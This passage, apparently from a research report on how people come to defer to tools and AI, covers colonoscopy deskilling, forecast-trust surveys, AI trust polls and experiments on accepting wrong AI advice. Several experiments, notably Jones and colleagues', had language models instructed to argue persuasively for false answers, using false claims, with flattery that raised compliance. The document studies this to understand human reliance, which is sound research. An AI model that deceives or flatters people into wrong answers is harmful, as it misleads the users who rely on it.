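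The doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided detection fell. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* instead describes the fall as following the end of AI use, which makes it sound more like a lasting loss. Doctors who were used to waiting for the software to draw a box may have searched less actively without it. Another study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. If that habit carried over, the doctors could have missed adenomas that they were still able to recognise.

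Something other than AI may explain the fall. The clinics did not introduce the software at random times, and no comparison group carried on without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may vary with the season. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the trial, seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The table shows how often they found a polyp they judged to be at least 5 millimetres across.

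| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The less experienced doctors' average detection rate kept over half of its gain, mostly because three of them, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. Almost none of the improvement remained once the analysis allowed for which doctor did each examination.

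The Norwegian trial is larger than the Polish study and its measurements were planned in advance, but it does not clearly refute the Polish finding. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Some doctors found the AI's sound signal disturbing. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

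The two studies also measured different things. The Polish researchers counted adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm, while the Norwegians counted polyps that the doctor judged to be of a certain size. Pedersen and colleagues cite a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years after the software arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved further. But over such a long period, ordinary experience could have made up for a loss of skill.

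None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months. In 2025, however, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised maths with a chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with no AI, but 17% worse in an exam taken without the chatbot. Pupils with the hint-giving version did about as well in the exam as those who had used no AI.

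This is stronger evidence of cause than any of the colonoscopy studies, but it concerns pupils failing to learn new material, whereas the Polish doctors apparently got worse at something they had done for years. It is also consistent with the calculator research, in which pupils kept their pencil-and-paper skills when teachers went on teaching those skills.

### Can practice restore a skill?

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall may have been temporary and that such losses disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their results are compatible with that, but they did not observe a recovery, because unaided detection had not measurably fallen among the doctors they studied. To observe one, researchers would need to take the software away for several months from doctors whose unaided performance had dropped, and see whether their detection rate recovered. Dahmani and Bohbot's drivers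 all kept using GPS, so that study can't show whether giving it up would help either.

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, which is a reason for optimism about arithmetic and route-finding. There is less reason for optimism about people who never learned the skill, such as trainees who have always used the tool. Faster relearning also doesn't help when the tool fails suddenly. A driver whose phone dies in the desert has no time to practise, and Leonard Snellman worried that forecasters would be out of practice on the very days when the computer was wrong.

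Regular practice might prevent the loss, and clinics could arrange it by switching the software off on some days, which would also give them an up-to-date record of what each doctor can find unaided. This would probably have made little difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors' patients, since those doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. The less experienced doctors, who most need the practice, had a detection rate 7.6 percentage points lower without AI, so about one more patient in 13 would have had a polyp missed with the software off.

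## Surveys: what people say about trusting tools and AI

If people come to trust a tool by using it, surveys that repeat the same question over many years should show trust rising as use becomes routine. *The Mathematics Teacher* asked in 1974 whether pupils should have calculators, and Pew asked in 2015 how often Americans used their phones for directions, but neither question measured how much people trusted the tools' answers. Researchers have repeated questions about trust in weather forecasts and AI, and trust did not simply rise with use in either case.

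### Confidence in weather forecasts

Lazo, Morss and Demuth (2009) surveyed 1,520 Americans online in November 2006. More than 96% used weather forecasts, and the average user saw or heard roughly 115 forecasts a month. Of these users, 85% had high or very high confidence in forecasts for less than a day ahead, while 78% had low or very low confidence in forecasts for 7 to 14 days ahead. Users rightly had less confidence in longer-range forecasts, which are harder to make.

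Lazo and colleagues think that people learned this from experience. That is plausible because feedback on forecasts comes quickly, but anyone could guess without that experience that next week's weather is harder to predict than tomorrow's. A better test is whether confidence changes when forecasts improve, which required a second survey. Lazo told UCAR, the university consortium that manages his research centre, that such surveys should take place every two to three years, but the next one came 16 years later.

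Lazo (2024), in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty (CoFU) 2*, reports how 1,202 Americans answered the same questions in May 2022. The table gives forecast users' average confidence on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| How far ahead | 2006 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 4.24 | 3.84 |
| 1 day | 3.93 | 3.69 |
| 2 days | 3.44 | 3.40 |
| 3 days | 2.99 | 3.12 |
| 5 days | 2.40 | 2.75 |
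| 7 to 14 days | 1.81 | 2.30 |

People still trusted short-range forecasts most, but the gap in confidence between the shortest and longest forecasts had shrunk by more than a third. The rise in confidence at five days is roughly what better forecasting would justify. Forecasts usually improve by about a day per decade, so a five-day forecast in 2022 was about as good as a forecast for just under three and a half days ahead in 2006. The 2006 answers imply a confidence of nearly 2.9 in such a forecast, and the 2022 respondents gave the five-day forecast 2.75. The fall in confidence at one day is harder to explain, since short-range forecasts had improved too.

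Careless answers could produce the same pattern, because someone who ticks boxes at random will average 3, which pulls high scores down and low scores up. But more than a third of the 2022 respondents would have had to answer at random to narrow the gap this much, and forecast users spent as long on the questionnaire as in 2006, about 29 minutes on average. Their satisfaction with forecasts also rose, from 3.79 to 4.03 out of 5, whereas random answers would have lowered it. Lazo says the survey can't explain the changes in confidence.

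People already used weather forecasts routinely in 2006, so the two surveys can't show whether trust rose as people got used to forecasts. People can also use a forecast without relying on it. In 2006, about 85% of users said that, more than half the time, they used forecasts just to know what the weather would be like.

### Drivers who follow directions they doubt

A survey could ask a representative sample of drivers whether they had ever followed a satnav direction they doubted. Polls commissioned by insurers and device makers deserve little weight, because a startling figure is good publicity for a company that sells insurance or newer devices.

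The answers would be hard to interpret even if the survey were well run. Robert Jones, who drove up a footpath at Todmorden, might have said yes, because he saw the path getting narrower and steeper. A driver who never doubted a satnav would have to say no, but may defer to it more than anyone. If better maps gave people less cause for doubt, the share answering yes could fall even if drivers still obeyed every instruction.

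### A credit score people think would work but dislike

Lenders can rely on credit scores whether or not borrowers approve of them. Pew Research Center (2018) asked Americans about an automated "personal finance score" calculated from many kinds of consumer data. Only 32% thought it would be fair to consumers, and about two-thirds called it unacceptable. But 54% thought it would be effective (Pew, *Majority of Americans say computer programs will always reflect human bias*, 2018), so many people evidently objected to a score they expected to work.

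Privacy was the most common objection, raised by 26% of those who found the score unacceptable, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018). Others thought the score unfair. A more accurate formula would not satisfy someone who objects to the data being collected.

Opinions also varied with what the algorithm was for. iTnews' *Algorithms viewed as 'unfair' by consumers* reports that 45% of Black respondents thought the finance score would be fair, compared with 25% of white respondents. When Pew asked about a score for people up for parole, more Black respondents (61%) than white respondents (49%) called it unfair.

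Pew's imaginary score used more information than an ordinary FICO score, which uses only the debts and payments in a credit bureau's file. Some people who rejected Pew's score might accept a FICO score, so the survey is only indirect evidence of how Americans feel about the scores lenders already use.

### AI: more use, less trust

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and the consultancy KPMG partly funded it. Of the respondents, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least one in five used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

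In 17 of the countries, the researchers could compare the results with a survey from 2022.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI | 52% | 43% |
| See AI as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people became more cautious as they used AI more and learned its limits, which would fit Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But people in the later survey may also have had a different technology in mind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and many people who answered the earlier survey had probably never used a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of Americans said chatbots were the first thing that came to mind when they thought of AI, more than named any other technology. Some of the fall in trust may therefore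 reflect what people think of chatbots rather than a change in their view of earlier AI.

Between countries, though, trust was higher where AI use was higher. In emerging economies such as India and Nigeria, 80% of people used AI regularly and 57% were willing to trust it, compared with 58% and 39% in advanced economies. But in the 17 countries, trust fell during two years in which AI spread quickly, so higher use does not necessarily bring higher trust.

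American surveys also found that use grew while people remained wary. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. About half now use some kind of chatbot, and a quarter use one every day. Yet 40% expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expect it to do good. Adults under 30 use chatbots most but are also the most pessimistic. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, 66% of them use chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over, and 48% expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

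People are wary of AI in medicine too, though many ask it for medical information. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with its use for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. A poll by the health research organisation KFF, reported in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), found that the share who asked AI for health information at least once a month rose from 17% in 2024 to 29% in 2026. Someone can consistently ask a chatbot about a rash and want a doctor to choose the treatment. More surprisingly, only 56% of those who asked at least monthly felt confident that they could tell true health information from false on a chatbot.

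### Why people distrust AI and still don't check it

About two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. The first figure is a share of employees, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of AI output goes unchecked. It also doesn't show how many of these employees distrusted AI, because people who use AI at work tend to trust it more than those who don't.

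Trust does seem to affect checking. Employees who trusted AI more said they scrutinised its output less, even after the researchers controlled for their knowledge of AI and several other factors. Trust had a much weaker link with how often they used AI. This suggests that people will use a tool they distrust if it is useful, but check it somewhat more. However, the evidence is only a correlation between self-reports, and employees who rarely check may trust AI because they have missed its mistakes.

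Employees with AI training were more likely than others to say that they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The latter difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. The same person may check some answers closely and use others without checking them.

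Some kinds of distrust give people no reason to check an AI's answers. Someone who fears for her privacy or her job won't ease that fear by checking whether a chatbot has the right date for a battle. Gillespie and colleagues found that people doubted AI's safety, security and effect on society more than its technical ability to give useful answers. Their question about trust covered willingness to share information with AI as well as to rely on its output. In a CNN poll reported by ABC News, 69% of Americans had little or no trust in AI companies to do what was best for their users.

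People who doubt an AI's answers may still have good reason not to check them. Suppose a worker thinks one AI answer in five is wrong. A wrong answer would cost her £5, and a check takes £1 worth of her time and finds half the errors. By the checking rule, a check saves her 0.2 × 0.5 × £5, or 50p on average, so it isn't worth making. If she came to think two answers in five were wrong, checking would only break even, so her stated distrust could double without changing what she did. If her employer bore most of the £5, she would have even less reason to check.

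People's behavior online suggests that many stop at the first answer. Search Engine Journal describes an earlier Pew study in which people who saw an AI summary above their search results clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Most people who saw a summary could hardly have compared it with its sources without clicking on something, though some no doubt had all they needed, and opening a link doesn't necessarily mean checking a claim.

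### Why a survey can't measure deference by itself

People who accept a tool's answer without thinking about it may not remember doing so. They may also overstate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible. More than half of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey said they avoided revealing when they used AI for work.

Asking people their opinion of a tool is no substitute for observing whether they follow it. Skitka's students underrated their cockpit aid, so a survey would have recorded them as mildly sceptical, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

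Even an honest survey response about checking doesn't show whether the checks worked. In this invented example, Anna and Ben each receive 1,000 answers from an AI system, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong answers among those checked | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong answers caught | 25 | 10 |
| Wrong answers followed | 25 | 40 |

In a survey, Anna would say she usually doesn't check, and Ben would say he nearly always does. Anna defers four times as often, but she carefully checks the answers most likely to be wrong, so she follows fewer wrong answers than Ben, who skims. Neither could report the figure in the last row, because they don't know about the errors they missed.

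An employer could fill in that row by planting known errors in a sample of harmless AI drafts and counting how many its staff let through. It could then compare the count with what the same people said about their checking.

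## Experiments: whether people override wrong AI advice

Psychologists have planted errors in AI advice to see how many people accept them. In most of their experiments, a large share of people followed the wrong advice, including some who had started with the right answer. People overrode a bad assistant more often once they had learned that its earlier answers were wrong. Some people also rejected correct advice.

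### Statistical models before chatbots

The best-known earlier experiments, by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues, used simpler advice. Dietvorst's participants had seen a model make mistakes before they decided whether to bet on it, while Logg's were told only that the advice came from an algorithm.

Neither design can show whether people catch a wrong answer. Dietvorst's participants chose between forecasters before they saw the new forecasts, so they had no particular forecast to overrule. Logg's participants could have ignored the advice, but the advice they got when guessing a stranger's weight was nearly right. A chatbot can also give reasons for its answer and reply to objections, which may make a wrong answer harder to reject.

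### Five conversations with an advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard, and participants got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an "advisor" and answered each again.

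The advisor was usually a language model from OpenAI. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false claims if necessary. They warned participants that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically.

In the first four conversations the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. In the fifth conversation the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of participants who switched to its answer.

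| Experiment | Feedback | Always right so far | Half right so far | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (participant unsure) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (participant unsure) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (participant confident and correct) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third (participant confident and correct) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to it, so the figures in the last two rows are for participants who gave up a correct answer. With feedback, 67% of participants switched to the wrong answer when the assistant had made no earlier mistakes.

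Participants with the perfect assistant had some reason to trust it. They had disagreed with it twice, and both times the feedback had shown that they were wrong. Participants with the always-wrong assistant had also disagreed with it twice, and had been right both times. Both groups acted on what they had learned, but a good record misled the first group, as it can mislead drivers who have followed satnav safely for years.

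Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 50 people. Yet participants without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the earlier conversations, they accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own but only 48% of the false ones. They did not seem to trust the assistant less afterwards, much as students who noticed a rigged calculator's errors went on using it.

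Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and falls only when people see evidence of error. In the fourth experiment, which compared a language model with human advisors, 83% of participants gave in the first time the model disagreed with them, while 50% gave in the first time a human did. In the first experiment, the share who gave in to the assistant that was always wrong fell from 56% to 35% over four conversations with feedback.

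However, confirmation that the assistant was right also seems to matter. In the third experiment, 67% of people who had seen their assistant be right every time then followed its wrong advice, compared with 38% of people who had an equally good assistant but no feedback. People who are sure of their own answer may be more willing to follow an assistant's advice instead once they have seen that it is reliable.

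People sometimes followed a bad assistant even after getting feedback on its answers. On questions they felt unsure about, 61% followed an assistant that had been wrong all four times, although people in that group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. Most users are likely to get far less evidence than these people had, because they often never learn whether a chatbot's answer was right.

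The assistant persuaded people largely through its arguments. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line answer labelled as coming from an AI, and 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Calculators and credit scores also give people little more than an answer.

An ordinary chatbot, which has no instructions to mislead, may back down when a user objects. Even the models in these experiments, which were told to defend wrong answers, sometimes did. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will reach half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, but the older model, GPT-4.5, had to argue for day five, and it conceded in 54% of conversations. The fourth experiment used GPT-5, which never conceded in 702 conversations. That experiment left out the sourdough question, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded on the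 remaining questions too. People may therefore get fewer clues that a newer model is defending a false answer.

### A chatbot for puzzles

Participants in those experiments had to talk to the assistant and earned nothing for a right answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people choose whether to ask a chatbot, and in one experiment paid them for correct answers. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, who gave 9,593 answers.

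The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Gizmodo gives this example: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give each person correct answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others.

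People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it led them into a mistake.

Across the three experiments, participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Many people get such puzzles wrong on their own, so the 15-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm the chatbot caused than the 73.2% figure.

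That fall was also smaller than the gain from correct advice. If both effects stayed the same whatever the chatbot's error rate, access to it would raise people's average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40), even if they followed most of its errors.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where someone deliberately hands over one task but keeps control of the problem. We can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether cognitive surrender occurred, because someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would give the same answer as someone who barely read it.

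There is some indirect evidence that participants did not check the chatbot's advice closely. Those who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on a test of reasoning were more likely to follow it. But people who reason less well may check carefully and still miss the error.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This improved performance, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy. Feedback had a large effect in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, perhaps because their worst assistant was wrong every time, so a participant who noticed the pattern could reject all its advice. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was sometimes right, so people could learn from feedback how often it made mistakes but still had to work out which of its answers were wrong.

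### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer a hard question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online texts rarely mention, so the language model they used was nearly always wrong.

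In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, advice that appeared automatically cut the share of declined questions from 35% to 1%.

In one of the experiments, AI raised people's average confidence rating from 29.6 to 75.9, while their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Other participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Those with AI asked for advice 4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44 without the incentives, and got 17% right. That was still about half the share for people who had the same incentives but no AI.

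Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the standard people apply when they decide whether they know enough to answer. Their figures are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the people with AI may have gone wrong just by believing the advice. Under those payments, it makes sense to answer whenever one is more likely to be right than wrong. Participants with AI and money at stake reported average confidence of 73.5, so if that rating can be read as a percentage chance of being right, they had good reason to answer. Participants without AI reported only 37.7 but declined just 21% of the questions, so, judged by their own confidence, they were the ones who answered too readily.

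The participants had little reason to suspect that the model was so bad at this subject. Newer models often gave correct answers when the researchers tried them, although all failed on the hardest question. With a better model, people who stopped saying "I don't know" would often have been right. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people believe plausible AI answers than that people would do worse with current models.

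### Who checks an answer

Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, but chatbot users can normally search the web. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, a chatbot's answer to each and a button that opened a web search. The chatbot was wrong on three questions. A browser extension recorded which pages each person opened, so the researchers did not rely on people's memories of what they had checked.

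Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. They checked more if they trusted chatbots less or thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but most of the variation in checking was between individuals, who tended to check every answer or none.

Every correct answer earned 10p, and wrong answers looked much like right ones, so under the checking rule it was not unreasonable to treat all six questions alike. About 41% of participants always checked, which is probably a higher proportion than in everyday life, because the search button was on the screen and participants knew the extension was recording them.

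Visiting more ordinary websites did not measurably improve accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources were confusing or conflicted. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot named a species of mosquito. A search would help more with a simple date or a train time.

A friendly tone made people agree with the chatbot's wrong answers more often. Roughly half of the participants got a version that used emojis and praised their questions, while the others got a neutral version. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, people were also more likely to give in when the model flattered them, but this was only a correlation because the researchers did not control when the model used flattery.

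Companies often give users a general warning that AI makes mistakes, to encourage them to check its advice. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the research on such warnings and found weak and mixed effects. In one study they reviewed, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who did not. Most of Jones and colleagues' participants also followed the AI's advice despite being warned.

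Citing sources works better, according to the review, because it makes an answer easier to check. Explanations without sources can increase people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail also looks promising. Under the checking rule, this may be because it tells them which answers to check, while a general warning raises their estimate of the error rate by the same amount for every answer.

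### Rejecting good advice

Someone who overrides an AI too often can do worse than someone who never does. Suppose an assistant is right 90 times out of 100. A user who accepts every answer ends up with 10 errors. If she instead corrects five of those errors but replaces nine right answers with wrong ones, she ends up with 14.

Some of Yazan and colleagues' participants made this mistake. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, including when it was correct. This suspicion also protected them when the answer was wrong, but they couldn't reliably tell which questions were hard for the chatbot.

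Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about money became less willing to accept an AI's advice as they made a series of personal finance decisions. The advice was sound throughout, so errors in it can't explain the decline. But participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so those who rejected good advice could not discover their mistake.

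The researchers blame the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's recommendation with one's own view. When the system withheld its advice on randomly chosen decisions, self-rated experts accepted more of the advice they did receive, while people less confident in their knowledge tended to accept less. Withholding advice when the system's confidence is low might therefore make experts more likely to accept the rest, but make the people who depend on it most less likely to do so.

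These "experts" had only rated themselves as knowledgeable, but professionals can also give advice too little weight. Wolczynski and colleagues cite Logg's work, in which professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than laypeople and were less accurate as a result. They also cite a 2021 study in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. Experience may help people resist wrong advice partly by making them resist advice in general.

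People can also lose the benefit of good advice without openly rejecting it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models did alone and no better than people who used their usual sources. The model users may have left out symptoms or misunderstood the replies, rather than distrusted the models.

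### At work and over a semester

Experiments with puzzles and film trivia can't show how often professionals override AI when a patient or client bears the consequences. Blanchard and colleagues found that studies of chatbot errors in real settings are still rare. The best recent field evidence comes from lending, where two groups of loan officers had a reason to disagree with the AI. Those at the Chinese small-business lender often overruled it, and those in Tian Lu's study made better decisions when encouraged to question it.

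Professionals with less reason to disagree sometimes don't check the AI's output at all. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented. Looking up a case is quick and would usually expose an invented one, so these lawyers should have checked even if they thought errors were rare. But the cases don't show how often lawyers defer to AI, just as satnav crashes don't show how often drivers defer to satnav, because a lawyer who finds an invented citation deletes it and never appears in the records.

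Other professionals stop using the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2022 field study of three radiology departments that used AI tools. In two of them, radiologists found it so demanding to reconcile the AI's findings with their own that they left the AI's findings out of their final judgements. A chatbot that can explain its findings might take less effort to work with than these older diagnostic tools, but it might also persuade people to accept more errors.

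A single laboratory session also can't show what happens when people build on AI's work for months. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 senior software engineering students through a semester in which teams designed and built a web application. The course encouraged them to use AI. Some students said they let it make design decisions and then write code they could not evaluate. When the code went wrong, they did not understand it well enough to fix it, so they relied on the AI even more.

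In terms of the checking rule, these students' chance of catching an error fell as the project grew. Laboratory experiments would miss this because each question is new, so an earlier mistake does not make the next one harder to spot. The evidence comes only from surveys and group discussions with students, not professionals, and there was no comparison group. But it suggests that repeated use can weaken people's ability to override AI even if they stop trusting it, as the student who called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter" seems to have done.

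Other students kept control of their projects or regained it. They asked the AI to work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and had it explain what it had written. Students said that relaxed deadlines and being taught how to work with AI had helped. They also needed to know enough about the underlying technology to recognise a mistake, and some had to learn this partway through the project.

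## Theory: four explanations of how deference becomes routine

Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice, but they don't show how following a tool became normal. There are four plausible explanations. People may have learned from experience that the tool is reliable, or they may just be saving effort. Employers and courts may have made deference the safe choice. Or the tool may come as part of something else, so nobody decides whether to trust it. Each explanation fits some of the everyday tools better than others, and they lead to different predictions about when people will override AI.

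### Learning that the tool works

Lee and See argue that people adjust their trust as they see how a machine performs. They draw partly on experiments Lee ran with Neville Moray in the early 1990s, in which people operated a simulated juice-pasteurising plant with a pump that sometimes failed. Operators' trust dropped after a fault and recovered gradually once the plant ran properly again. They tended to use the automatic controls when they trusted them more than their own skill.

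If most deference arises because people stop checking once their checks stop finding errors, then it is mostly sensible. Weather forecasts fit this explanation best, because they improved over decades and anyone could easily check them.

Credit scores fit this explanation worst, because lenders came to depend on them without the experience it requires. Rona-Tas says the argument over whether scores were more accurate than loan officers was "mostly settled with surprisingly little direct evidence".

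Lee and See point out that people learn about a machine mainly by using it, so someone who distrusts it may never discover that it has improved. Similarly, people who trust it completely may never check it, and then they learn only about errors that become obvious without checking.

This explanation predicts that people will override AI less as it improves, and more again after errors they can see. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments behaved much like this when they got feedback but not when they got none, so the prediction holds only where people find out about the errors.

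### Saving effort and missing rare failures

*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, calls relying on a machine too much "misuse" and neglecting a useful one "disuse". One cause of misuse is that watching a reliable machine is dull and competes with other work. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did two tasks by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at noticing its failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When their only task was to watch the engines, people noticed the system's failures well in both cases.

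The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment, which she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, also had a second task to distract them. But professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulator study that Mosier led, a false message warned pilots of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that experts and teams are also prone to these errors, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent them.

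Rarity by itself makes errors harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

If AI errors work the same way, overrides should fall faster than errors do. These invented figures show what that would look like for a system that becomes ten times more accurate:

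| Per 1,000 answers | Old system | New system, same attention | New system, less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that users catch | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong answers overridden | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers followed | 50 | 5 | 9 |

The new system was still wrong ten times in 1,000 answers, but a manager who saw only one justified override might conclude that it was almost perfect. Even so, inattentive users follow far fewer wrong answers than they did with the old system. They would be worse off only if each remaining error did more than about five and a half times as much harm as an error did before.

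Moray objected that missing a rare failure doesn't prove carelessness. Someone with several things to watch should look least often at the one that seldom goes wrong, and will therefore miss some of its failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. One way to tell whether people are sensibly saving effort or being careless is to raise the stakes, which should make them start checking again only if they were saving effort. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback improved people's answers but wrong advice still did harm, so people may have been both saving effort and being careless.

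Among the everyday tools, this explanation fits spelling checkers best, because Galletta's stronger writers overlooked errors that they had the skill to find. Robert Jones, who drove up the footpath at Todmorden, is the hardest to explain this way, because he was paying attention. Robert Reys's estimators are also hard to explain this way, because they had already made their own estimates before they deferred to the calculator.

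A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance. Commission errors came partly from ignoring other information and partly from believing that the aid had better judgement. Inattention therefore better explains why people miss what a tool fails to flag than why they follow its wrong instructions.

### Making deference the safe choice

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to fixed calculations when outsiders distrust them, while experts with secure authority prefer their own judgement. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict cost-benefit rules for its dams and harbours while rival agencies and business interests were attacking its projects. British actuaries were more secure, and in 1853 they told a parliamentary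 committee that no formula could replace their judgement.

Credit scoring is the best example. At hearings in 1974, an industry representative complained that fixed criteria would take away lenders' freedom to choose their customers. Lenders later benefited from giving up some of that freedom, because a formula was easier to defend under Regulation B. According to Rona-Tas, scoring also made screening cheap, and the small loans on credit cards were not profitable if screening each applicant was slow and expensive.

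Satnav fits this explanation worst. No regulator or employer makes private drivers follow it, and magistrates convicted Jones for doing so. If people deferred only when deferring protected them from blame, drivers should be among the most sceptical users of any everyday tool.

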